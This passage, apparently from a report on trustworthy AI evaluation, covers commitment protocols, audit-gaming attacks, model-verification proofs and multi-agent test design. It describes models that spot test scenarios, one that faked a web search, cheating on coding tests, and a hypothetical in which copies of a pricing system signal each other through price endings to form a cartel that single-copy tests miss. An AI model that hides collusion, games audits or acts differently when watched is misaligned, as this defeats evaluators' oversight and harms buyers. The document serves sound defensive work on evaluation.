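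Even a replay that looks real can give a badly wrong estimate of how often rare behaviour occurs. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The replay predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it happened in 35.2. The prediction was too low by a factor of 21, although the difference was only 0.03 percentage points. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay software and the real service.

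Real records also describe the past, and may contain few of the dangerous situations that a safety test is meant to cover. An evaluator may be unable to publish the records with the generator for privacy reasons. The test then depends on a secret database, which the designers of the CAPTCHA ruled out.

### Imitating the surface

An evaluator can instead keep an artificial scenario and make it look more like real use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated the instructions and tools of Claude Code, a programming assistant. When the simulated tasks were ordinary, even the best model picked out the simulated session in only 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. But the models still recognised the scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, because the task itself was suspicious. Similarly, if rivals hardly ever propose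 a cartel openly in real use, a scenario from the market generator that includes such a proposal would still look like a test, even with realistic names and costs.

Better imitation can also make a test less suited to its purpose. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used one AI model to simulate the people and tools around the tested model. For each step, the simulating model drafted several versions and revised them using criticism from a copy of the tested model. The table shows how often the tested model judged a simulated transcript more realistic than a real one; a perfect imitation would score 50%.

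| Tested model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The scenarios also followed their instructions less closely, especially for GPT-5.5, whose criticism often overlooked the test's purpose. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) raised the same measure from 4.6% to 32.8% by supplying real instructions, tool definitions and code. How often models cheated didn't change significantly, so recognizing a test may not have affected cheating much in those tests.

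### Testing with a classifier before release

Before publishing a generator, the evaluator can train a classifier to tell generated cases from real ones. On cases it hasn't seen, the evaluator then measures the gap between how often it labels generated cases as generated and how often it labels real cases that way. People inspecting the cases by eye can miss differences that a classifier finds. *Modeling Fly Social Behavior with Agent-Centric Pose Forecasting* (2026) describes simulated groups of flies whose movements differed from real ones in ways that experts would not easily notice. A classifier told real from simulated with 92% accuracy from just the first four frames of the simulation. With equal numbers of each, that is a gap of 84 points. As a check, the researchers trained a classifier to separate two halves of the real data, and it did no better than guessing.

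A large gap means the generator needs work. A small gap is harder to interpret, because D depends on the best possible detector and the evaluator has tried only a few. Once the generator is public, a developer with enough real cases can make unlimited test instances and train a better classifier. The tested system may also be a better detector than those the evaluator tried. The evaluator can ask it to sort test cases from real ones, but Li and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

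## Committing to a test and revealing it afterwards

If an evaluator publishes a score of 87% after a test and says that the seed was 4711, readers can't tell whether it chose that seed before or after the test. To let them check, the evaluator can publish a commitment before the test. A commitment is a value that fixes the seed without revealing it. After the test, the evaluator reveals the seed, and anyone can check that it matches the commitment.

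### Hash commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. To commit to a message m, the evaluator draws a long random number ρ, called a nonce, and publishes

c = H(m, ρ)

Later the evaluator reveals m and ρ, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with c. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, require two properties of a commitment:

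- Hiding: c reveals nothing about m.
- Binding: nobody can feasibly find two different messages that fit the same c.

Hiding keeps the seed from the developer, and binding stops the evaluator from changing the seed later.

The nonce matters because many secrets are short enough to guess. Suppose the evaluator uses a 32-bit seed and publishes H(4711) without a nonce. The developer can hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until a hash matches. At a billion hashes per second, trying all 4.3 billion seeds takes about four seconds. Anyone could find a mark out of 100 or the answer to a multiple-choice question even faster. With a random 128-bit nonce, they would have to guess the nonce as well, which isn't feasible.

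Binding can also fail through carelessness. If the evaluator publishes only the first 64 bits of the hash, it can find two seeds whose hashes share those bits after a few billion tries and decide later which one to reveal. Another mistake is to write the seed m and the nonce ρ one after the other without fixing their lengths. The string 4711835 could then mean seed 4711 with nonce 835, or seed 471 with nonce 1835. The formal definition that Luck and colleagues use fixes both lengths in advance.

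### A protocol in seven steps

A test of the pricing system from the earlier examples could run as follows. Each step prevents a particular kind of cheating.

1. The evaluator publishes the generator, the scoring code and a plan, with the exact version of each. The plan states how many markets the test will use, which beacon value will help to set the seeds, and what happens after a technical fault. Without this step, the evaluator could change the scoring once it had seen the answers, for example by accepting prices within 10% of the competitive price instead of 5%.
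2. The developer freezes the system and publishes a commitment to it. The commitment covers the weights (the numbers set by training), the surrounding software and the settings. Without it, the developer could go on training after learning the seeds, or claim later that a different version took the test.
3. The evaluator draws a random 128-bit number r and publishes a commitment to it. Without r, a tested system with access to the web could calculate the seeds from the beacon value. Without the commitment, the evaluator could wait for the beacon value and then try different values of r until it liked the result.
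4. The beacon publishes its value b at the announced time, and the evaluator calculates the seed for market number i as H(r, b, i). If the evaluator used r alone, it could do its seed grinding before committing.
5. The evaluator runs the system on every market and publishes a commitment to the complete transcripts. This has to happen before the reveal, because afterwards anyone can run the generator, read the scoring key and write perfect answers into the transcripts.
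6. The evaluator publishes the score by an announced date. Without a deadline, it could bury a bad result by saying that the test was still going on.
7. The evaluator reveals r, the nonces and the transcripts. If it never did, nobody could open the commitments, and it could have made up the score.

An outsider can then check r against its commitment, look up b in the beacon's archive, calculate the seeds, rebuild the markets and mark the transcripts again. Rebuilding 1,000 markets takes about a second, and none of this requires running the AI system. The developer does not open its commitment, so its weights remain private.

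If some transcripts are too long or too sensitive to publish in full, the evaluator can hash each transcript separately, then hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left, forming a Merkle tree, and publish that last hash as the commitment. To show that a particular transcript was among the original 1,000, the evaluator reveals it along with about ten other hashes. If the evaluator has marked 5% of the transcripts wrongly, a random sample of 60 will include at least one wrongly marked transcript about 95% of the time. Someone other than the evaluator has to draw the sample after the commitment is published.

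The seven steps combine established techniques. The template by Luck and colleagues centers on committing to a system before anyone draws the test data. SMT-COMP mixes the entrants' numbers with a later public value, and in Blum's coin toss one side commits before the other speaks. The sequence itself is new, was assembled for this example, and has no security proof of its own. The proof by Luck and colleagues covers only part of it, because they assume an auditor who follows the rules. Steps 3 to 7 mostly protect against an evaluator who might break them.

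### Models that pass an audit they have seen

If a protocol doesn't specify the order of steps 2 to 4, a mathematically correct certificate can be worthless. Luck and colleagues showed this in July 2026 for schemes that certify a private model. The company commits to its model and then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the model reaches, say, 95% accuracy on an audit dataset. This proof convinces the auditor that the statement is true without revealing anything else, so the auditor never sees the model. These schemes are vulnerable because the company often knows the audit data before it commits.

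Their example is an insurer that has to prove that its model judges claims accurately, but would rather deny most of them. The insurer takes every case in the audit dataset with its correct answer. For each one, it adds invented cases that differ very slightly in one feature and are labelled "deny". With 20 features, that makes 40 invented cases for every real one. It then trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of checks on their features, until the tree fits all of this data. The tree gets every audit case right and denies almost everything else. The training follows the standard procedure, so the insurer could even supply a valid proof that it trained the model correctly.

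Luck and colleagues tried a version of this on six public datasets on subjects such as employment, credit and crime. The audit set had 1,000 cases, or 500 for the smallest dataset, and they kept 30% of the data to test the models on cases outside the audit. In one attack, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh cases from the same source. At full strength, the attack also reverses the labels of the ordinary training data, so a model can do worse than chance on yes-or-no questions.

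A similar attack made unfair models look fair. The gap between how often men and women got a favourable decision was close to 0 on the audit data but close to 1, the largest possible, on fresh data.

An auditor could try to catch this by checking whether the training data and the audit data look alike, but Luck and colleagues proved that a company can pass one common check, Welch's t-test, by adding enough copies of the audit cases to its training data. They also report that the attacks work when the company knows only a small part of the audit data. This is harder to judge because the experimental setting that controls how much the company knows also controls how many other labels the attacker reverses. Their proofs cover decision trees, and they call their evidence on neural networks preliminary. But the attack is a deliberate form of instance leak, and language models can memorise test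 questions.

Luck and colleagues then reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three are vulnerable as designed, and the other three become vulnerable if the auditor uses a public dataset, an option suggested in the papers that introduced them. Many of the nine papers don't specify when the company gets to see the audit data. They stress that the cryptography in these schemes is sound. However, it proves a fact about only one dataset, and a customer wants to know whether the result will hold for new cases.

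In one scheme that resists the attack, by Daniel Kang and co-authors, the client reveals the test set only after the company has committed to its model and the client has committed to the test set. Both sides put down a deposit, and the company loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it promised.

The template that Luck and colleagues propose has three stages: the company commits to the model, the auditor draws n fresh cases at random, and the company proves that the committed model passes on them. Suppose the auditor will tolerate an error rate of t and allows a margin of δ. It accepts the model if the measured error is at most t + δ. Two guarantees follow:

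- A model whose true error is at most t fails with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nδ²).
- A model whose true error is above t + 2δ passes with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nδ²).

This is again Hoeffding's bound, which applies because the sample is independent of the frozen model. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, both probabilities are below 0.1%. An auditor that tolerates a 5% error rate accepts a measured rate of up to 7% and can be confident that the true rate is at most 9%. Halving the margin to 1 point requires 40,000 cases.

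The guarantee covers only the distribution that the auditor samples from, so if the cases come from the market generator, the certificate applies only to generated markets. The system trained on 100,000 generated markets made mistakes in only 4% of such markets. It would probably receive a certificate for a 5% error rate, even though it prices unfairly in 38% of real markets.

The template also can't certify properties that depend on the training data, such as differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in that data. A company can weaken that protection by entering the same person's record many times, and no fresh audit case would show it.

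### What outsiders still have to trust

Even if an evaluator follows all seven steps, outsiders can check only some of what they would like to know.

| Claim | After the reveal |
|---|---|
| The evaluator fixed r before b appeared | Anyone can check |
| The seeds, markets and scoring keys follow from r and b | Anyone can check |
| The transcripts are the ones the evaluator committed to | Anyone can check |
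| The score follows from the transcripts | Anyone can check |
| r stayed secret until the last answer | Needs trust |
| The committed system wrote the answers | Needs trust |
| The evaluator dropped no failed run | Needs trust |
| Customers get the committed system | Needs trust |

Dropping runs can raise a score substantially. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of pricing fairly in each market, independently on each run. An evaluator could run the whole test three times and keep only the best transcript for each market, and every hash would still match. The system would fail a market on all three runs only 6.4% of the time (0.4³), so its score would rise from 60% to about 94%. Real systems vary less than this between runs, so the gain would be smaller.

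A short deadline for step 5 leaves less time for extra runs, but the evaluator could do them in parallel. If the system runs on the developer's servers, the developer's records show how many requests came in. That helps only if the developer and evaluator aren't working together.

A secret r can leak without leaving a trace. An evaluator could give it to a favoured developer, who could then calculate the seeds as soon as the beacon value appeared. By then the developer has committed to its system and can't retrain it. But if the developer runs the system on its own servers, it could still insert answers from the scoring key.

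The developer may also sell a different model from the one it submitted. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a commercially attractive model may not do well in audits, which gives developers a reason to swap versions. They suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it. This is easy to introduce, but customers would still have to trust the developer to attach the right identifier. A hash of the weights is harder to misuse if someone can check which weights produced an answer.

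### Proving which system answered

The obvious check is to run the committed system again and compare its answers, but the developer would have to show somebody its weights, and the answers might differ even if the developer was honest. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *IMMACULATE* that the same calculation on a graphics processor can give slightly different results each time. If a tiny difference changes one word early in an answer, everything after it may change.

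Guo and colleagues get around this by comparing the scores that a language model gives every possible token (a word or part of a word) before choosing the next one. The provider commits to these scores as it answers. For an audit, it recalculates them with a high-precision version of the model that is forced to choose the same tokens. Rounding causes small differences with a stable pattern, while a different model causes much larger ones. The provider then proves that it calculated the differences correctly, without revealing the model.

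The method applies only to a random sample of requests, so it slows the service by about 1%. In an illustrative calculation, if a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches only 1% of those, auditing about 3,000 requests would still expose the provider with 95% probability.

This works when a provider saves money by secretly serving a cheaper model to many customers. A developer cheating on a test might instead use a better-behaved, more expensive model for the 1,000 test markets and the ordinary one for everybody else. Guo and colleagues exclude attacks that raise the provider's costs, and they assume that the provider can't tell an auditor's requests from a customer's. For a test, the developer would therefore have to give proofs for the test answers, and afterwards for a sample of answers to real customers.

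Full proofs are slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkLLM needs about 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with up to 13 billion parameters, and leading models are much larger. The pricing system sets 100 prices in each of 1,000 markets. At 15 minutes each, proving all 100,000 prices would take one machine almost three years, while proving a random 100 would take about 25 hours. If a different system had set 5% of the prices, a sample of that size would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. These proofs also require the model to calculate only with whole numbers, which suits graphics processors badly, so the developer would have to test a special version of its system.

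Anchuri and colleagues propose a much faster check that proves less. The server uses a Merkle tree to commit to every intermediate number in its calculation. The client then picks a number at random from the network's final layer and checks that it follows from the numbers feeding into it. The client picks one of those numbers and repeats the check, working back to the input. Checking isolated numbers at random worked badly because the differences between two models tend to appear only in the late layers.

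A check along one path takes milliseconds. In experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, it always detected a model that behaved very differently. The guarantee covers only such models, so a developer that made small adjustments for the test might go undetected. The basic version of the check also reveals some of the model's weights to whoever runs it.

Trusted hardware is the most practical option at present. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner can't look into. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded. Guo and colleagues put the slowdown at about 20% on NVIDIA's H100 chips, compared with the thousandfold overhead that Anchuri and colleagues give as typical for full proofs. However, everybody has to trust the chip maker and hope that nobody finds a way into the enclave.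 The method also works only on certain chips, so companies that use others, such as Google's own processors, would have to redesign a lot of their infrastructure.

### Double-blind tests

Enclaves can also hide the test from the developer while it runs. Normally the questions go to the developer's servers, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators can't verify the developer's promise not to keep them. If the developer sent the model to the evaluator instead, it would have to trust the evaluator with weights that are expensive to produce and easy to copy.

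In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of one of Google's smaller models in which neither side saw the other's secrets. According to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by the non-profit OpenMined, two institutes tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves on Google's cloud. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, went first, using unpublished prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed, using its own prompts. Each side used OpenMined's software to submit its material and approve what would run. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

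In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried the same software without confidential material, using the old model GPT-2 and part of a public set of biology questions. Bucknall and colleagues mention an early demonstration in which the evaluator could still see the model's architecture.

The 2026 pilots protect the two parties from each other, but the public can't check a score because the prompts and responses stay hidden. Commitments let the public check a score but don't give the parties that protection. An evaluator could combine the two methods by running the generator and the tested system in one enclave and revealing r at the end. The enclave could also sign the hash of the weights it had loaded, which outsiders could compare with the developer's commitment from step 2. If it also signed a count of the runs, dropped runs would be harder to hide. The pilots ran on computers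 owned by the company whose model was being tested, so their secrecy depends on the enclave keeping that company out. Enclaves are designed to do this, but some evaluators may prefer another company's cloud.

### The cost of revealing a seed

Once the evaluator reveals r, the 1,000 markets are public, and the next system may have trained on them. Luck and colleagues see this as the main practical limit of their template. They suggest that auditors collect fresh data each time, audit continuously on customers' requests, or use secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Each of these is laborious or expensive for insurance claims, whereas an evaluator with a generator only needs to pick new seeds.

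For a generator, the main drawback is that comparisons between systems become less precise, as with Eisner's puzzles. Suppose this year's and next year's systems both price fairly in 80% of markets. If each is tested on a different set of 1,000 markets, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If both are tested on the same 1,000 markets and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points. An evaluator who uses new markets every year therefore needs twice as many of them for the same precision.

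A compromise is to commit to two secrets, r₁ and r₂, and draw half the markets from each. The evaluator reveals r₁ after this year's test, so outsiders can check half of the score immediately. It keeps r₂ secret until next year's system is frozen, and uses the markets drawn from r₂ to test both systems. The secrets must be independent, or revealing r₁ might give away r₂. The developer also mustn't keep a copy of the markets its servers received during the first test, which again means relying on a promise or an enclave.

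### Committing to answers or scores

A test without a generator can also use commitments. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, which contains ten questions from their own mathematical research. They had solved all ten, with proofs of about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online. They posted the answers in encrypted form and, according to United Nations University, scheduled the decryption key for release on 13 February, about a week later. Scientific American gave the time as just before midnight.

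The mathematicians made the questions public and kept the answers encrypted. This let AI systems search the whole internet without finding the solutions, and made it hard for the mathematicians to change an answer after seeing what the systems produced. Encryption is not quite a commitment, because some common methods let a sender prepare a file that decrypts to two different texts under two different keys. Nobody has reason to suspect that here, and also posting a hash of the answers would have ruled it out. A test generator needs no separate commitment to its scoring key, because the key follows from the seed.

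The other steps were mostly missing. Participants ran their own systems, and nobody verified how much help people had given them. There was no fixed grading scheme, because a question can have several correct proofs and only an expert can judge a new one. Revealing the official proof therefore didn't settle who had passed. The mathematicians had also tried questions on Google's and OpenAI's models beforehand. They had switched off the use of their data for training, but Google still kept it for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

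Abouzaid and colleagues write that the questions, once published, "cannot be reused in the future". This is a much greater loss than publishing a generated test, since they estimate that a mathematician might produce only a few such questions a year.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's next round, which dealt with several of these gaps. This time the organisers ran all the tests themselves. Each of four AI systems got all ten problems at once, on a new cloud computer, and had 24 hours to solve them without human help. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names before about 30 experts graded the proofs. They had committed in advance to publishing the code, the logs and the experts' reports. Between them, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems with at most minor errors.

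A technical fault left one of the 40 expected solutions missing, which the organisers reported. Readers have to trust them that there were no other runs, and the models still ran on their developers' servers. That may be good enough for ten problems and a handful of well-known mathematicians, but an evaluator with a stake in the result would find it harder to ask for the same trust.

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, August 2026) describes a scheme that uses commitments for scores. Many tests use one AI model to grade another's answers, and the grader may give higher scores to well-known models. In this scheme, the grading model hashes its score with a secret nonce and records the hash on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter later. The grading model is told which model wrote the answer only after the hash is recorded. It then reveals the score and the nonce,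 and a program on the blockchain checks them against the hash. If the hash didn't include a nonce, anyone could work out the score by hashing every possible score and looking for a match.

To show that graders need this, Pardasani and Singh had seven models grade three models' answers to 58 questions, once without the author's name and once with it. Some scores went up when the name was shown. For example, Llama 3.3 gave GPT OSS an average of 1.56 points more on nine political questions (p = 0.0033). But Pardasani and Singh made many comparisons. On the factual questions, only one of the 18 pairs of grader and author shows a difference with p below 0.05, about what chance alone would produce. On the subjective questions, two pairs do. None of these results, including the one for Llama, would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons. Bias towards famous names is plausible,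 but this pilot is too small to establish it.

The scheme stops a grader from changing its mark after learning the author's name. It can't stop the grader from recognising the author by style, as Pardasani and Singh acknowledge, or the operator from mentioning the name beforehand. The operator could also grade the same answer several times and commit only to the mark it preferred. Pardasani and Singh ran their trial on a test blockchain, which shows that the program works but gives outsiders no independent record. Any public record that the operator can't rewrite could replace the blockchain, as long as its dates reliably show that the mark was committed before the name was revealed.

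## Simulations with many interacting agents

Outsiders can rebuild a simulated market from its seed only if the generator's code determines everything except the tested system's prices. Many newer simulations fill the market with other AI agents that search, bargain and react to each other, so the seed determines much less of what happens.

### What the seed fixes

Suppose a larger version of the simulated market has 10,000 agents. The seed can fix the starting conditions (each agent's money, stock and costs), the days on which new buyers arrive, the supply shocks, and when each agent acts. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace where 100 agents trade goods for their users, each agent has a set probability of acting in every two-hour step, and a seed could determine which agents act in each step.

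Even with the same seed, arrivals and shocks can differ between runs if the whole program takes its random numbers from one sequence. If the tested agent makes an extra search that uses up a number, every later arrival changes. The evaluator can avoid this by deriving a separate seed for each purpose, such as H(seed, "arrivals") and H(seed, "shocks").

The seed doesn't fix what the other agents do. An agent built on a language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero, the model should in theory always pick the most likely token, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. In practice, the output of models that run on a provider's servers varies even then, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), partly because rounding depends on how many requests the server processes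 together.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these small variations on several types of graphics processor. They hardly affected tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but they were significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, where decisions are close, such as whether to match a rival's price cut. Suppose each decision has a 0.1% chance of coming out differently when somebody repeats a run. With 12 sellers making one decision a day for 100 days, the chance that all 1,200 decisions come out the same is about 30%. With 10,000 agents it is practically zero, and a single different price can change what everybody else does afterwards.

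Timing also affects results. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents deal with the agents of restaurants and other businesses. The agents run as separate programs and don't take turns. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. Delays on a busy server could therefore affect which business makes a sale, whatever the seed.

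### Repeating a run

To let others replay a run exactly, the evaluator has to publish or record:

- the seed and the exact version of the simulation's code
- the version, settings and instructions of every model
- the order in which messages arrived
- every reply from every model

*Causal Agent Replay* treats the model's reply as the one input that nobody can recalculate, so its software records the reply and reruns everything else. Running the model locally is an alternative, since a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed gave exactly the same replies when rerun. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) likewise recommends either storing replies or using a local open model under controlled conditions.

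A recording of a simulation lets outsiders check a score, but like records of real markets, it can't show how the other agents would have responded to a different system. To test another system, the evaluator must be able to run the other agents again. *BazaarBench* first runs a base market in which all 100 agents use the same model. Starting from a saved state of that market, it switches 20 agents to the tested model while the other 80 keep the base model. All 100 keep their goods and histories. Two of the three base models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, belong to OpenAI. If the company withdraws them, nobody will be able to rerun those markets with the same population.

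Bansal and colleagues published their code and used invented customers and businesses, partly to make their experiments repeatable. Any developer can therefore practise in the same marketplace, so a fair test would need new businesses and probably new agents to run them.

### Why a run counts as one observation

Suppose the evaluator runs the market of 10,000 agents 20 times, with a new seed each time, and trading never collapses. That involves 200,000 agents, but only 20 independent chances of a collapse, because the agents in one market all depend on each other. If q is the chance of a collapse per run, the chance of seeing none in 20 runs is (1 − q)^20. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this 5%:

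q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The true risk of a collapse could be as high as 14% per run. Someone who wrongly counted every agent as an independent trial would get a bound of 0.0015%. Larger markets may be more realistic, but they don't lower the bound. To bring the bound below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 runs without a collapse.

Comparing systems also requires many runs. If the market collapses in 3 of 20 runs with one pricing system and in none of 20 with another, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

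Averages over agents have the same problem in a milder form. Each run corresponds to a family in the earlier formula, so if the correlation between agents in the same run is only 0.1, the 200,000 agents provide about as much information as 200 independent ones.

For a fixed number of runs, the evaluator usually learns the most by using each seed once. Repeating a seed shows how much the models' random choices change the result within one market. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) isolates this kind of variation by giving agents simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs comes from the model.

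### Melting Pot

The other agents in the simulation also affect what the score measures. Fresh seeds give an unbiased estimate of the tested system's average mark over all seeds with the test population of agents, but not with the different population it may meet in real use. A developer who knows the test population can also train against exactly those agents.

Melting Pot is a collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind whose game worlds are public. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, let developers train in each world as much as they liked, but not with the partners used in the test. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, more than doubled the number of worlds. Two contests followed, one with the same games and one with language models. In the table, a scenario is a world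 together with a particular set of partners.

| Test | Public | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot, 2021 | 21 worlds | Partners in about 85 scenarios |
| Melting Pot 2.0, 2022 | Over 50 worlds | Partners in over 250 scenarios |
| Melting Pot contest, 2023 | 4 worlds and 22 scenarios, including their partners | 51 scenarios |
| Concordia contest, 2024 | 5 types of world, with practice scenarios | 14 scenarios, then the other finalists |

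In the first two tests, only a rule prevents researchers from training their agents with the partners. The whole collection is open source, and Agapiou and colleagues rely on researchers not to cheat.

Agents often scored much lower with new partners. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the whole group's reward. In a game where cooperation pays only if others cooperate too, these agents did about as well in training as selfish ones. With unfamiliar partners, their scores were closer to those of an agent that moves at random. They had trained only with cooperators, so others could exploit them. In version 2.0, agents trained with the standard methods scored close to random in several groups of games, including one where players cook together. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners.

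The effect can also go the other way. *marl-jax* (2023), a software library for training such agents, reports agents that scored 65.94 in their training world and 0.89, 109.11 and 0.22 in three scenarios with held-out partners. The partners may not explain all of the variation, because scenarios can also differ in how many places the tested agents fill. But an evaluator who drew a thousand seeds with one set of partners would have learned little about scores with the other two.

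### The Melting Pot contest

In the 2023 contest, 73 teams entered the development phase, which used the 22 public scenarios, and eight of them beat the best earlier method. In the final phase, 23 teams competed on the 51 held-out scenarios, and eight beat that method (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). The share of teams that beat it rose from 11% to 35%, probably because many weaker teams had dropped out. The teams had also spent ten days adjusting their agents to scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios, so those 12 were no longer a fresh test.

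Most entries played 80 episodes in each of the 51 held-out scenarios, or 4,080 episodes per entry. This gives precise scores for those scenarios, but much less information about new kinds of partners, and even less about worlds other than the four in the contest.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each world instead of training a model. In one world, players claim territory and can eliminate each other. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the team's agents began there with a fixed routine of turning and firing a harmless beam. They treated any neighbour that didn't perform the routine as an outsider and attacked it when they could reach it. Trivedi and colleagues show two tested agents killing the only outsider and then sharing the land.

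This worked even though the partners were secret, because the team only had to recognise its own agents. The contest ranked teams by the average reward of their own agents, so harming others didn't directly lower a team's score. In hindsight, the organisers would also have measured the partners' rewards. They suspect that the held-out scenarios resembled the public ones more than they had intended.

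A later analysis, *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), supports the suspicion that high scores didn't always mean good cooperation. It estimated each entry's abilities from its results across scenarios. The top entries were more likely to score well where cooperation wasn't needed, and some lower-ranked entries seemed better at cooperating.

### The Concordia contest

The next contest used agents built on language models, which talk to one another in situations such as haggling over fruit or organising a strike. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. All 25 teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and submitted only the software around it. For the 14 held-out scenarios, the organisers changed the time, the place, the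 number of players and the partners.

The average score on these was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the public scenarios, which Smith and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. Because the settings and the partners changed together, this drop can't show which mattered more.

The final round is better evidence about partners because the five best agents and a simple baseline agent played against each other, rather than mainly against partners the organisers had written. The table shows their Elo ratings, which rank players by their wins and losses.

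| Rank with the organisers' partners | Rating there | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1588 | 1433 |
| 2 | 1577 | 1538 |
| 3 | 1566 | 1476 |
| 4 | 1564 | 1561 |
| 5 | 1562 | 1533 |
| 16 (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The agent that led the earlier round came last, behind the baseline, and the agent that had been fourth won. Some of this may be luck. A 24-point lead, the gap between first and fourth place in the earlier round, means winning only about 53% of the time. The ratings in the two rounds also come from different sets of opponents, so only the order is comparable. But four ways of ranking the finalists gave the same top three, and the former leader wasn't among them.

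An evaluator may therefore have more reason to hide the partners than the seed. But replacing partners takes more work than drawing a new number. DeepMind had to design, train and quality-check its partners. Some of them cooperate until another player has cheated them k times, then retaliate for the rest of the game. A generator could create partners like these more easily by drawing k from the seed, along with other traits such as patience or greed. The developer would then know the range of possible partners but not which ones the system will meet.

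Smith and colleagues published the agents and the version of the code they used. Anyone with the same language model can therefore repeat the contest, but its partners are no longer secret.

### Copies that recognise each other

A developer can train one system on the output of a public multi-agent generator. It can also fill a simulated market with copies of that system and train them together, over the generator's whole range, until they coordinate.

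Suppose every copy of a pricing system sets a price ending in 37 cents on each of the first three days so that other copies can detect it. If other sellers' price endings are evenly spread, each of those sellers has a one-in-a-million chance of doing the same. Copies keep prices high when they detect each other and compete when they don't. The system will therefore price fairly in any test that puts only one copy in each market, whatever the random seed. In a real town where four of five sellers use the system, the copies will form a cartel.

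This can happen without any bad intent, because agents that train together learn to rely on each other's habits. Leibo and colleagues saw this in a game about running chemical reactions. Agents trained with one method did well in their usual group but badly when copies of a single agent filled every place, because some had learned specialised roles that only worked if other agents did the remaining tasks.

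That trial is a useful model for an evaluator, who can put copies of the tested system in two seats, most seats and all seats. The number has to vary because copies might cooperate only when they hold a majority. The evaluator should also score the effects on everyone else, such as the prices buyers pay. The Concordia contest disqualified multiple entries from one participant and entries that overlapped heavily. This rule makes it harder to bring hidden allies into a contest, but it can't stop a company from selling the same system to competing shops.

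### Behaviour that changes after publication

Real sellers and buyers adapt to new systems and to what they learn about them. A generator that was accurate when published can therefore become outdated, and fresh seeds will only produce more examples of the old behaviour. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection to economic forecasts in 1976. He argued that people change their habits when a policy changes, so earlier patterns may not last.

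*Magentic Marketplace* found that agents prefer the first offer they receive. Businesses that knew this would have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food. A generator based on their earlier behaviour would still produce slower restaurants with better food, whatever its seed.

Publishing the generator can itself cause such changes, because rivals can read the code too. If systems get full marks for matching every price cut, a rival might make brief, deep cuts to push them into selling at a loss. Those systems would have high scores despite a weakness that nobody had exploited when the evaluator wrote the generator.

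A successful system changes its own surroundings even if nobody reads the code. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or the majority on the road. That share could change overnight if, for example, a competitor recalled its cars. The evaluator can test with different shares, as Melting Pot does, but can't list in advance every way people might respond.

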